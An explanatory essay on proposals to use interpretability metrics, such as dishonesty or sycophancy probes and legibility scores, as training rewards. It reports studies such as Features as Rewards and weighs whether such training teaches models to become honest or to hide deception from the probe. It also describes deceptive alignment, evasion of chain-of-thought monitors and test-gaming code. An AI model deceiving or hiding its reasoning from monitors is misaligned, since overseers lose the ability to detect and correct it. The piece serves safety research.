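# Interpretability metrics as training rewards for transparent goals

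## What the survey proposes and what its sources say

Interpretability research examines the inner workings of AI systems to learn how they produce their behavior. Most of this work studies models without changing them. A more ambitious proposal is to use interpretability measurements in training. Developers would compute a score from a model's inner workings, or from the explanations it gives, and train the model to raise that score, in the hope that it would stay open about the goals it pursues. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023) describe the idea in one sentence of their long survey, *Large Language Model Alignment*. They credit it to Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction and what technical work might lower that risk.

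A large language model is a neural network that continues text piece by piece. As it processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Developers commonly refine such a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a procedure gives each answer a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually comes from a second network, a reward model, which developers have fitted to people's preferences between answers. This kind of reward depends only on the text, regardless of what the network computed to produce it.

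Shen and colleagues define interpretability as the methods, models and tools that help people understand a system's inner workings, decisions and actions. They divide it into transparency, which means tracking the inner states behind a behaviour, and explainability, which means the system can give reasons people can follow. One of the simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier applied to a model's activations. Researchers run the model on two kinds of text, such as honest and dishonest answers, record the activations, and fit the classifier to tell the two apart. The probe then returns a dishonesty score for any new text. That score is an interpretability metric, as are measures of how simple a model's explanations are or how well people can predict the model's behaviour after reading them. The proposal changes a good deal depending on which of these metrics goes into the reward.

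Shen and colleagues are concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so protects a different goal of its own. They take the idea from Evan Hubinger and his co-authors, who listed three conditions for it in 2019. The model must have a goal that extends beyond a single training update, be able to represent what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. When all three hold, good behaviour in training is weak evidence about the model's goal, because a reward based on outputs can score an honest model and a deceptive one equally. In 2023, Shen and colleagues treated deceptive alignment as something predicted only in theory so far.

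### One sentence in Section 6

The survey makes this proposal at the start of its section on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into parts that people can understand. Shen and colleagues list three uses for such work in alignment. First, developers could audit a model, particularly before release, to look for misaligned or mistaken outputs and the reasons behind them. Second, "interpretability evaluation metrics could serve as reward functions for optimizing AI alignment". They say the purpose is to give AI systems an incentive to keep their goals transparent, for example by avoiding deceptive alignment. Third, developers could monitor training and notice new behaviours or abilities as they emerge.

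The middle item differs from auditing and monitoring, which only examine a model. Including an interpretability metric in the reward changes the model in whatever direction improves the metric.

Shen and colleagues don't define goal transparency, though it presumably means that overseers can tell from a system what it is pursuing. They name no metric, training algorithm or experiment, and the subsections that follow, on attention, the network's other layers and single neurons, never return to the idea. The closest thing in those subsections is SoLU, an activation function (the step that makes a network's layers non-linear) that Elhage and others designed so that single neurons would correspond better to single human-readable features. SoLU makes a network easier to read through its architecture rather than through a reward.

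Interpretability tools in 2023 could not have produced a trustworthy score for a large model's goals, which may explain some of the brevity. The same authors report that most mechanistic work used toy language models of one to four layers or simple predefined tasks. They also describe superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

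The survey doesn't warn that a model trained on an interpretability metric may learn to score well without having more transparent goals. This omission is harder to excuse, because the survey covers both the general problem and an example of it. Its discussion of outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want, includes Goodhart's law, the rule from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The example is in its account of ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers normally add a KL penalty to the reward to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of the starting model. Without this penalty, Shen and colleagues explain, a model may learn to write gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

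For monitoring the training process, the survey cites Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), which arranges transparency tools in eight levels. The last is "worst-case robust-to-training transparency for deceptive models". A tool is robust to training if it still gives correct answers after developers have trained directly on its output. The survey's proposal needs tools at this last level, and Hubinger argues that the worst cases, especially those involving deception, are harder to solve.

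Goal transparency, if it could be achieved, would meet a requirement of scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge unaided. Elsewhere in the survey, Shen and colleagues write that these methods assume people can discern a model's intentions, and that a model able to hide its intentions would undermine the methods.

### What ARCHES says

Critch and Krueger are more tentative and more specific. Their agenda covers twenty-nine research directions, starting with transparency and explainability. In the passage the survey cites, they write that perhaps good metrics for transparency or explainability could serve as objectives that guide or constrain the training of complex systems. They later suggest changing a system's objective function or architecture to require a degree of explainability to human inspectors.

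The survey suggests several things such an objective might contain. One is a mathematical model of communication in which speaker and listener each consider the other's aims. Another uses occasional human ratings of how understandable a system's explanations are, and fills the gaps between them with frequent automatic ratings from software built to follow human dialogue. The survey also cites psychological findings that people tend to like explanations that are simple and useful for later predictions, and suggests turning those preferences into objective functions. A further example is robots that move in ways that make their destination obvious to a human partner.

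All of these measure how well a person can follow the system. None of them checks whether the system has a good goal, and this part of the agenda doesn't mention deceptive alignment. Critch and Krueger want to prevent a broader problem here, in which developers release a powerful system without noticing that it is misaligned. They draw a comparison with the law requiring businesses to keep records that an outside authority can inspect. Similar internal records might let people spot undesirable patterns in an AI system's thinking before those patterns lead to harmful acts. They come closest to discussing deceptive alignment under the next direction, on AI systems that report calibrated confidence. There they allow that safety reports may be harder to produce for a system capable of planning to deceive the assessment, and suggest that other transparency techniques might detect the planning.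 They propose this as a form of inspection and don't suggest training on the result.

Critch and Krueger also give two warnings that are directly relevant to the survey's proposal, but Shen and colleagues don't repeat either one when they make it.

Critch and Krueger discuss a system by Hendricks and others that explains its image classifications in sentences. These explanations were after-the-fact rationalizations that didn't always match the procedure that had produced the classification. Critch and Krueger insist that explanations should inform people, never appease or convince them. If developers optimize explanations merely to convince, then "the system is essentially being trained to deceive humans" in the cases where it has made a mistake. The same objection applies to a careless version of the proposal that rewards a model for how satisfied people are with its account of itself. A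 comfortable false account can score as well as a true one, and it scores higher when the truth is awkward. Critch and Krueger's remedy is to aim for faithfulness, the match between the explanation and the actual reasoning. That's the right target, but scoring faithfulness requires independent access to the actual reasoning, which is what the explanation was supposed to provide.

The other warning comes two directions later, in a discussion of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification. Critch and Krueger compare the specifications to the data that machine-learning researchers hold back from training to test a classifier. If human developers can run every safety check while they design a system, they may fix only the problems those checks catch, and the checks then no longer provide an independent test. Critch and Krueger call this an instance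 of Goodhart's law and conclude that when the stakes are very high, some verification criteria "should always be withheld from the design process" and kept for the final decision on deployment.

They wrote that about people and proofs, but the argument extends easily to a training algorithm and a probe, since it started from training and test data. A training algorithm can overfit to a check at least as readily as a team of engineers can. For the survey's proposal, the advice would be to hold at least one interpretability tool out of the reward and use it to judge the finished model.

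### A paper about self-driving cars

For the part of the sentence about goal transparency, the survey cites a different work, the 2017 conference paper *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, but that paper doesn't support the claim.

The paper is mostly about uncertainty in self-driving cars. A car's software runs in stages, from perception through prediction to decision, and McAllister and colleagues argue that each component should pass on its uncertainty so that an early error doesn't become a confident mistake at the end. Interpretability is one of their three themes, along with safety and compliance, and by it they mean that the car can explain its actions. For example, if a passenger asks why the car suddenly moved left, it can answer that it was giving a cyclist more room. They want such explanations to help passengers trust the car, make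 the public comfortable with the technology, let engineers validate the software, and settle liability after an accident. They don't consider a system that hides a goal of its own, and in their setting the passenger and the engineers already know what the car is for.

One idea in the paper comes close to the other half of the survey's sentence. For networks that learn the whole route from camera to steering, McAllister and colleagues recommend auxiliary losses, extra training terms that make the network also produce intermediate outputs such as depth, motion and a labelled map of the scene. People can use these outputs to debug the car, and the extra terms also help the network learn faster. This is a training objective that makes a system more readable, and the paper would be a reasonably good citation for that point. But developers can check a depth map against the world, whereas they have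 no such correct answer for a model's goal. The paper also relies on reassurance, which is hard to square with Critch and Krueger's warning, because a car whose reward depended on how reassured its passengers felt would be learning to reassure them.

### Relaxed adversarial training

The survey does describe a training scheme centred on interpretability, but in another section and under another name. Section 5.2 covers methods for inner alignment, which means making sure that a model acquires the goal its training objective specifies. In that section, Shen and colleagues summarize Hubinger's 2019 proposal for relaxed adversarial training.

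Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves and then trains the misbehaviour away. This fails when nobody can construct the input. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only when shown the factors of a huge number that no one has yet factored. An adversary can easily describe that situation but can't produce it. The relaxed version therefore requires the adversary to supply only a description, called a pseudo-input, of a situation likely to bring out unacceptable behaviour. A separate overseer then examines whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, and the model is penalized if the overseer concludes that it would. In a fuller version, the penalty is the estimated probability that the situation comes up after deployment, multiplied by the estimated probability that the model misbehaves if it does.

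The overseer cannot run the model on a situation that exists only as a description. It has to work out the answer from the model's internals, which is why Hubinger identified transparency as the core obstacle. Shen and colleagues report this and call for more research on both the scheme and the transparency it needs. In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) suggested a related but more practical scheme, in which the adversary disturbs the model's activations instead of its input. One commenter welcomed the post because implementing relaxed adversarial training had felt like a roadblock.

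Relaxed adversarial training is a more detailed version of the survey's proposal that uses a penalty instead of a reward. It also shows that someone has to decide what the tool should detect and that the training is only as good as the tool's output, neither of which the single sentence in Section 6 mentions.

### Two readings of the proposal

"Interpretability evaluation metrics" can mean two things, and they lead to different training schemes.

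Developers could reward a model for being readable. The metric then measures how easily people or tools can follow the model, regardless of what they find. A model with a bad goal and clear internals would score well, and people would see the bad goal and could decide what to do about it. Critch and Krueger had this approach in mind, and the auxiliary outputs of McAllister and colleagues fit it too. It also matches the survey's wording better, since a system that maintains goal transparency is one whose goals people can see, good or bad. The weakness is that a model could earn a high average score by being clear about grammar and arithmetic while the small part of its computation that bears on its goals remains obscure.

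Developers could instead reward a model based on what an interpretability tool finds in it. For example, a probe could score each answer for dishonesty, and the model would earn more when the score is low. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post about the opinions of a leading interpretability researcher, states the general idea that good tools let developers give feedback, through a loss penalty or a reward function, on the process behind an output as well as on the output itself. The appeal is that training acts directly on the bad goal, whereas a reward for readability would only expose it. But the probe's score can fall either because the dishonesty goes away or because it stops showing up in the activations that the probe reads. The reward is the same in both cases, and researchers still dispute how far developers can steer training towards the first.

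Relaxed adversarial training combines rewards for a favourable reading and for transparency. The penalty depends on what the overseer finds, so a model does better when the reading is favourable. If the overseer clears a model only when it can see enough to rule out misbehaviour, it also penalizes the model for being opaque.

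## How a reading of a model becomes a reward

A reward for readability needs a number that goes up as a system becomes easier to follow. Robotics has had such a measure since 2013, and Critch and Krueger drew on it for their example of robots that make their destination obvious. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what people expect when they know the goal. It is legible if people who don't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently from the motion so far.

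Moving predictably can conflict with revealing a goal early. Suppose two bottles stand close together. A robot arm that reaches straight for the right-hand bottle moves predictably, but for much of the way it could be reaching for either. An arm that first swings out to the right takes a longer, less predictable path but reveals its target almost at once.

### Scoring how early a goal shows

The journal version of this work, by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, gives the score as

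legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ is the robot's path and G* is its actual goal. P is the probability an observer assigns to that goal after watching the path up to time t. The weight f(t) favours early moments and is often T − t, where T is the duration of the motion. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

*Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) replaces the integrals with sums over time steps, which makes the score easy to work out by hand. For example, suppose there are three steps with weights 3, 2 and 1. If the observer gives the right-hand bottle probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on the straight path, the score is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 6 = 0.60. On the curved path, probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 give a score of 0.81. Nearly all of the difference comes from the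 first two steps, because the observer is fairly sure by the third step on both paths.

The probabilities come from a model of the observer, who expects the robot to be efficient, for example by keeping its path short. For each possible goal, the model adds the distance already travelled to the shortest remaining distance, then subtracts the length of the shortest path from the start. The likelihood of the goal falls exponentially as this excess grows. Suppose both bottles are 10 units from the start and equally likely at first. The arm has travelled 4.2 units and is now 6 units from the right-hand bottle and 7 from the left-hand one. The excess is 0.2 for the right-hand bottle and 1.2 for the left-hand one, so the observer gives the right-hand bottle a probability of about 0.73. Researchers still use this model. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), for example,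 has the same score, with path length as the cost and T − t as the weight.

The score depends on a list of possible goals. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) makes this explicit by defining legibility over the human observer's own hypotheses about the goal. Listing the goals is easy with two bottles, but nobody has a comparable list of the goals a language model might acquire in training.

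It also depends on the model of the observer, which researchers built by hand in the earlier methods that *SLOT-V* (2022) reviews. That model can easily be wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected HERB, a two-armed robot, to reach for a bottle, and got five different reasons for the paths they imagined. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time.

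The most awkward requirement of the survey's proposal is G*. A robot arm's designers can check an observer's guess because they know which bottle the arm is reaching for, but a language model's developers don't know what goal it is pursuing, which is why they want transparency. They could use the goal they intended in place of G*, but that would reward the model for appearing to have that goal, and a deceptively aligned model would score well.

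Even with a known goal, a planner can push the score too far. In the two-bottle case, the score keeps rising as the swing widens, however strange the path becomes. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited the path cost and tested seven limits, with 297 usable responses from people watching a simulated robot. People recognized the goal best at a limit of 40. Raising the limit further, up to 320, neither improved recognition nor significantly reduced it. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a motion. Those who saw the motion produced at 320 were less confident about the goal than those who saw the one at 40, and more inclined to believe that the robot was going for neither object. The observer model did not include "neither" as a possible goal, so the score could not reflect their confusion.

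### A readability term inside a network

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) also put readability into the training objective, in this case for image classifiers. The layers of these networks contain many small pattern detectors called filters. In an ordinary classifier, one filter may respond to both the head and the leg of a cat. Zhang and colleagues wanted each filter in the upper layers to respond to a single part of a single kind of object.

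The method uses a set of templates for what a filter's response should look like. Each positive template concentrates activity around one location in the image, and a negative template represents no activity, for images of other categories. An extra training term rewards a close statistical match (high mutual information) between the filter's responses and these templates. A weight, λ, sets how much this term counts relative to the ordinary goal of classifying correctly. The method needs no human labels for object parts such as heads or legs.

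Zhang and colleagues also measured how reliably each filter overlapped a body part that people had marked in the image. On one set of animal photographs, the average score for a network called VGG-16 rose from 0.495 to 0.770. Accuracy fell from 98.66% to 95.39% when the network had to recognize one category at a time. When it had to tell six animals apart, accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60% under one of the two training losses.

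This is decent evidence that training on a readability term can make a network more readable, partly because the final check used human labels that training never saw. But it's a modest kind of readability, because an image classifier has no goals to hide and this one had no incentive to respond to a cat's head in a way the templates would miss.

### From labelled examples to a penalty

The other version of the proposal rewards a model for what a probe finds in it. The developer first fits the probe to labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. In the simplest case, the probe multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results. The developer then combines this score with the ordinary reward. A general form is

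R = R_task − λ · s(h) − β · KL

R is the total reward for an answer, and R_task is the usual reward for doing the task well. The activations are h, and s(h) is the probe's score, which is high when the probe detects the unwanted property. The last term is the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The weights λ and β set the strength of the two penalties. The KL term serves much the same purpose as Dragan and Srinivasa's limit on path cost, because it keeps training close to the region where the score is still informative.

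An early test of this approach targeted sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) subtracted λ times a sycophancy score from a reward model's output, with no KL term. Positive scores mean a sycophantic answer and negative scores the opposite. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 3 and a sycophancy score of 2, while a frank answer has a reward of 2.5 and a sycophancy score of −1. The flattering answer still has the higher adjusted reward when λ is 0.1 (2.8 to 2.6), but the frank answer does when λ is 0.5 (3 to 2).

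Papadatos and Freedman fitted the probe on about 400 labelled examples, and what it learned depended heavily on the labels. In one set, made up of opinion questions, the sycophantic answer always agreed with the user. When they trained the probe on that set alone, it learned to penalize any agreement, even with true statements. They added questions on which the user was sometimes right, and counted agreement as sycophantic only when both the user and the assistant were wrong.

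In the test, a language model commented on poems after the user had claimed to like or dislike them. It wrote up to 32 comments each time, and the scoring formula picked the best, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. With an ordinary reward model called UltraRM, choosing from more comments made the selected feedback more sycophantic, but adding the sycophancy penalty reversed this trend. With a smaller reward model, choosing from more comments reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

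The test is mild because Papadatos and Freedman never trained the language model that wrote the comments. They only selected among its outputs, so it could not adapt to the probe. The probe also read the activations of the reward model that scored the comments, so it could show only how that model represented the flattery.

### Where the score enters training

Developers can use a probe's score in several ways, which differ in the information they give the training algorithm. Suppose a model writes two answers to the same question, and a dishonesty probe scores them 0.9 and 0.3.

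The developer can use the scores as penalties in reinforcement learning, as in the formula above. The algorithm then receives one number per answer, without information about how the probe computed it. Any change in the model's internal representation of dishonesty is a side effect.

A probe's score can also go directly into the training loss. Because the probe is a mathematical function of the activations, the training algorithm can compute how to change every weight in the model to lower the score. Zhang and colleagues trained their filters this way, with their own readability term instead of a probe. This method is efficient, but it lets the algorithm lower a dishonesty score by shifting the activations without changing the model's text.

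Preference training uses only the ranking. The developer labels the answer that scored 0.3 as the better of the pair and trains the model to prefer it. The label would be the same if the scores were 0.31 and 0.3, so training ignores the size of the difference unless the developer adds it back in another form.

Finally, the developer can use the probe as a filter, discarding every answer that scores above some threshold, such as 0.5, and training on the rest. This changes what the model learns because some answers are left out of training, but the remaining answers earn no extra reward for a lower score, so one that scores 0.49 counts as much as one that scores 0.01.

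### Whose activations the probe reads

The h in the formula can come from the model in training or from a frozen copy of the starting model. The model in training is the obvious choice, since its goals are the ones at issue, but its activations change as training goes on. A probe fitted at the start may gradually stop measuring what it once did, a problem called representation drift. Developers can refit the probe as they go or run it on the frozen copy. With the frozen copy, the trained model writes an answer, the copy processes the same text, and the probe reads the copy's activations.

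When the probe reads a frozen copy, the model in training can affect its score only through what it writes. It can't lower the score by changing its own internals, though it might still find wording that causes a wrong reading. Using a frozen copy also rules out the usual form of the direct-loss approach, because a written answer is a series of discrete choices, and gradients can't pass back through them to the model in training.

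This protection has a serious drawback for goal transparency, because the frozen copy shows only how the old model represents a piece of text. If the new model has acquired a hidden goal and writes an ordinary answer to protect it, the frozen copy will process an ordinary answer, and the probe can't detect the new model's motive. A probe on a frozen copy is in effect a kind of reward model, since its score depends only on the text even though it uses a network's internals.

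### Features as Rewards

The most complete example of using a probe in the reward comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that favours this kind of training more generally. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models state confidently. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model from Google, on about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers in fields such as biology, law and history.

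Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, labeled the data by picking out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers, searching the web, and marking each claim as supported or hallucinated. Prasad and colleagues then fitted four probes to Gemma's activations. The first finds claims as Gemma writes an answer, and the second estimates the probability that each claim is false. When that probability is high enough, the system returns the claim to Gemma in a separate exchange, where Gemma can maintain, retract or correct it. The third probe scores retractions. Corrections have their own probe because a good correction must also supply a true replacement.

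The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by two other scores, one for whether the text is legible and one for whether it is on topic. The original Gemma assigns these two scores by reading the text. Multiplication is stricter than the subtraction in the general formula, because a nonsensical response gets almost no reward even if its probe score is high. During training, the reward probes ran on the original model's activations, so this was a frozen-copy design. Prasad and colleagues also imposed a 60:40 ratio of corrections to retractions to keep the model from defaulting to retraction, the easier skill.

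After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Ten percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting repairs (retractions and corrections) into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each repair. Without the insertions, the reduction was 31%, about what the untrained model achieved with the same monitoring and with its repairs inserted. Much of the 58% reduction therefore comes from using probes while the model is answering rather than from using them as a reward.

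The ten points are the more interesting result for the survey's proposal, because the model's ordinary answers also improved even though the reward scored only repairs made in a separate exchange.

Prasad and colleagues checked for several shortcuts that could have produced this result. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it didn't improve simply by claiming less. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. The reward probes identified good repairs about equally well from the trained model's activations and the original's. This suggests little harmful drift, although the test used a single training run.

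When the researchers chose the best of 256 repairs, the probes beat Gemma's own ratings of its repairs by nearly 15 percentage points. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost about $344,064 over the first 300 steps, compared with roughly $3,818 for the probes. The probe figure covers computing the rewards, and the probes still depended on Gemini for their labels.

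That dependence affects the evaluation too, because the final count of hallucinations used the same prompts and tools as the original labels. A mistake that Gemini makes consistently could pass from the labels into the probes and then go unnoticed in the results. Prasad and colleagues audited examples by hand to guard against this. They conclude that learning to be accurate was easier for the model than evading the probe, though they say more training could change that. The finished system caught only 56% of the hallucinations in the trained model's answers. Of those, it corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

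### Why none of these probes reads a goal

The probes described here detect hallucination and sycophancy, and dishonesty is another common target. All three matter for alignment, but none is a goal, and a deceptively aligned model could also give accurate, frank answers.

Getting labels is a large part of the difficulty. Gemini could label hallucinations because it could look up the facts, and Papadatos and Freedman could have GPT-4 write sycophantic answers and then check them by hand. To fit a goal probe in the same way, researchers would need models whose goals they already knew. They could perhaps train models to have chosen goals, but they would then have to show that the probe also works on goals a model picked up by accident.

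A frozen copy wouldn't be much use for such a probe either, since the goal belongs to the model being trained. Developers would have to read that model's live activations, and would lose the protection against drift that *Features as Rewards* relied on.

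## Why training against a tool may spoil it, and the replies

A model penalised for what a dishonesty probe detects can either become honest or hide its dishonesty. Which one training favours depends partly on how much task reward the model loses by each. Suppose λ is 1 in the reward formula and the KL term is left out. A deceptive answer earns a task reward of 3 and a frank one earns 2.5, while the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting the probe scores gives totals of 2.1 and 2.4, so training favours the frank answer. But if the model can represent the same deception in a way that scores only 0.1, the deceptive answer's total rises to 2.9, and training favours deception. Training would favour frankness again only if hiding the deception lowered the task reward enough. A reduction of 0.7, for example, would bring the hidden deception's total down to 2.2, below the frank answer's 2.4.

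Training also has to find the disguise. It changes the model in small steps, so it may hide a rewarded behavior through a series of slight shifts in activations, each lowering the score a little, more easily than it removes the behavior.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made this argument in 2022 as item 27 in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. The list is on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He writes that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts is "partially optimizing for more aligned thoughts" and partially for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". He concludes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The word "partially" leaves open how much of the pressure goes each way, and most of the later disagreement is about that split. In item 26, he points out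 that knowing a system is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build one that isn't. Training on the detector would seem to fill that gap, which helps explain why anyone would want to do it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the argument into a rule in 2025. Steven Byrnes quotes it in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026): "The Most Forbidden Technique is training an AI using interpretability techniques." Mowshowitz would let developers train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to inspect that method, because they rely on that technique to find out when the model is misbehaving. His post drew on work at OpenAI by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, which showed that training against a monitor of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before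 answering, can teach the model to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

Researchers who want to study training on internals dispute the distinction between training on outputs and training on anything else. They argue that all alignment training optimizes some proxy for what developers want, and that developers routinely train on outputs even though a model can learn to produce answers that score well on a reward model without being good. Whether internals are a worse target is an empirical question that nobody has settled. Internals might also show things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well for the right reasons or because it recognized a test, which developers worried about deceptive alignment need to know.

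This is a good reply to an absolute ban, but it doesn't remove the two ways out. Some critics accept that outputs are proxies too, but still insist that developers keep some method of inspecting the model that they never use in training.

### What a pass is worth afterwards

The case for keeping a tool out of training depends on what its test results can prove. Critch and Krueger made the same point about verification criteria. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models are honest and half are deceptive, and an interpretability tool passes 95% of the honest ones and 10% of the deceptive ones. Out of 1,000 models, 475 honest and 50 deceptive ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 90% chance of being honest.

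Training against the tool could then have either of two results:

| Situation | Honest models | Deceptive models that pass | All models that pass | Honest among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training against the tool | 50% | 10% | 52.5% | 90% |
| Training only teaches hiding | 50% | 90% | 92.5% | 51% |
| Training also makes most models honest | 90% | 90% | 94.5% | 90% |

If training only teaches deceptive models to hide, a pass is little evidence that a model is honest. In the last case, a model that passes is again about 90% likely to be honest, but nearly all of that confidence comes from knowing that 90% of the models are honest, which a developer can't learn from the tool. The developer would see 92.5% of models pass in the bad case and 94.5% in the good one, and would struggle to tell which had happened.

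A held-out tool that still passed 95% of honest models and 10% of deceptive ones would easily separate the two cases, passing 52.5% of the models in the bad case and 86.5% in the good one. The training might have succeeded, but the developer needs the held-out tool to find out.

One reply is that interpretability isn't yet a good enough test to be worth protecting. Some of the researchers who defend this work don't trust any existing lie detector. If a detector passed 60% of honest models and 50% of deceptive ones, a pass would raise the chance that a model is honest only from 50% to about 55%, so spoiling the detector would lose very little evidence. That's fair for weak tools, but a detector that weak would also make a poor training reward. If the tools improve enough to make good rewards, there will be more evidence to lose.

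Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay defending the company's use of interpretability in training, calls the conflict "a real tension" and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute. They might include sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that people can label. A final test happens once before deployment, so it can use slower methods, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, or AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

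How much protection this gives depends on how different the tools are. Goodfire concedes in a footnote that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information. If training led a model to represent information differently, several apparently independent tools could fail together. The company puts more hope in highly expressive tools, which could recover information stored in less familiar forms.

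### One blind tool, or an unreadable model

Training against a probe could do two kinds of damage. It might move a model's dishonesty out of the direction the probe reads but leave it easy to find by other means, in which case the developer could fit a new probe to fresh examples. Or it might change the model so much that no available tool can recover the information. This would be far worse, because fitting a new probe wouldn't help.

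Training against a frozen probe mainly risks spoiling that one probe, because the model only has to avoid one fixed pattern and isn't particularly pushed to avoid others. A continuously updated probe is harder to fool, since each refit can detect dishonesty that has changed form. But if the model never becomes honest, refitting keeps pushing it towards forms of dishonesty that this kind of probe can't detect. Refitting may therefore make the training work better but also make its failures worse.

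A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a stronger form of refitting, in which the developer builds the probe inside each training step so that the algorithm accounts for how the probe will change when the activations do. A simple shift in the activations would then fail to evade the probe. The commenter acknowledges that the model could still encode the difference between truth and lies in a complicated way spread over many layers, but doubts that training would often produce this, because the added complexity would have no other benefit.

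That doubt has some basis. A model can act on a deceptive plan only if later parts of its network can use the plan in some form, so scrambling it completely would ruin the deception too. This limits how well the plan can be hidden, but the network could still use a plan encoded in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning does less damage than sending gradients directly through a probe. Some think it should, because it doesn't provide information on how to alter the activations. Others think the direct method will mostly break the particular probe, while reinforcement learning will teach the model more generally to think in ways that don't set off detectors. If so, reinforcement learning could do more damage to held-out tools.

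### Giving training another way to succeed

Goodfire's main answer to the two-ways-out argument is to avoid opposing what training would teach. The company wants to look at what a model would learn from each piece of data and then choose which lessons to keep. Its example is basic maths written in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts makes a model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to break the proposed update into labelled parts, some about maths and some about pirate speech. A developer could then keep only the maths parts.

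Deleting the pirate parts from each update doesn't work, because the data still rewards pirate speech and the model learns it another way. Goodfire says other algorithms do allow this kind of selection. It groups the methods that have held up in its experiments under the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backprop is the procedure that calculates how each weight should change).

The principle makes most sense when a model has another good way to do the task. Suppose a coding model can pass its tests by writing working code or by writing code that recognizes the tests. If both earn about the same reward, even an imperfect obstacle to cheating may steer training towards working code, but if cheating earns much more, the reward strongly favors finding a way around the obstacle. In the earlier example, a deceptive answer earned 0.5 more than a frank one, and that gap made hiding worthwhile.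 A developer who closed the gap by fixing the task reward would have much less need for a perfect probe.

Critics answer that choosing among the parts of an update is safe only if people can identify and correctly interpret every part. Otherwise the training pressure shifts to the parts they have missed or mislabelled. Goodfire accepts that its tools are incomplete and that the meaning of a model's parts can drift during training. Pirate speech, which anyone can recognise, is also much easier to check for than a hidden goal.

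### Byrnes's open loop

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks straightforward training on interpretability is almost certainly a very bad idea for these models, unless the tools become so good that problematic thoughts could not escape detection, which he considers unlikely. He defends training on interpretability for a different kind of AI, modelled on the brain.

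He starts from compassion, noting that people can feel bad merely because they believe a distant friend is suffering. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to something inside a person's learned picture of the world, and he counts this as a natural form of training on interpretability. He argues that such training doesn't immediately undermine itself because the brain keeps beliefs and desires apart and updates them differently. Beliefs change when predictions fail, and desires change with reward, so a penalty for a deceptive thought would make the thought less attractive without changing how the belief system represents deception.

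On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a correction that weakens this claim. Suppose the belief system already contains two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. The reward wouldn't create the undetected plan, but if the system happened to try that plan, the reward would encourage it to do so again. Partial versions might also lead the system to the full plan step by step. So the pressure to hide remains, though it is slower and less direct.

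He doesn't think the arrangement is very robust in people either. Some people find their reaction to eye contact so overwhelming that they learn to avoid triggering it. They still understand perfectly well when someone is angry with them, but their innate reaction no longer responds to that accurate belief.

Current language models don't have this separation between beliefs and desires. A commenter suggested creating something similar with gradient routing, a method that limits particular updates to chosen parts of a network. Rewards from an interpretability tool would then change only the parts responsible for desires. The commenter didn't know whether such parts exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable. For now, Byrnes's defence is a reason to study new designs, but not much of a reason to add a probe to today's reward functions.

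### From a loss term to a choice among finished models

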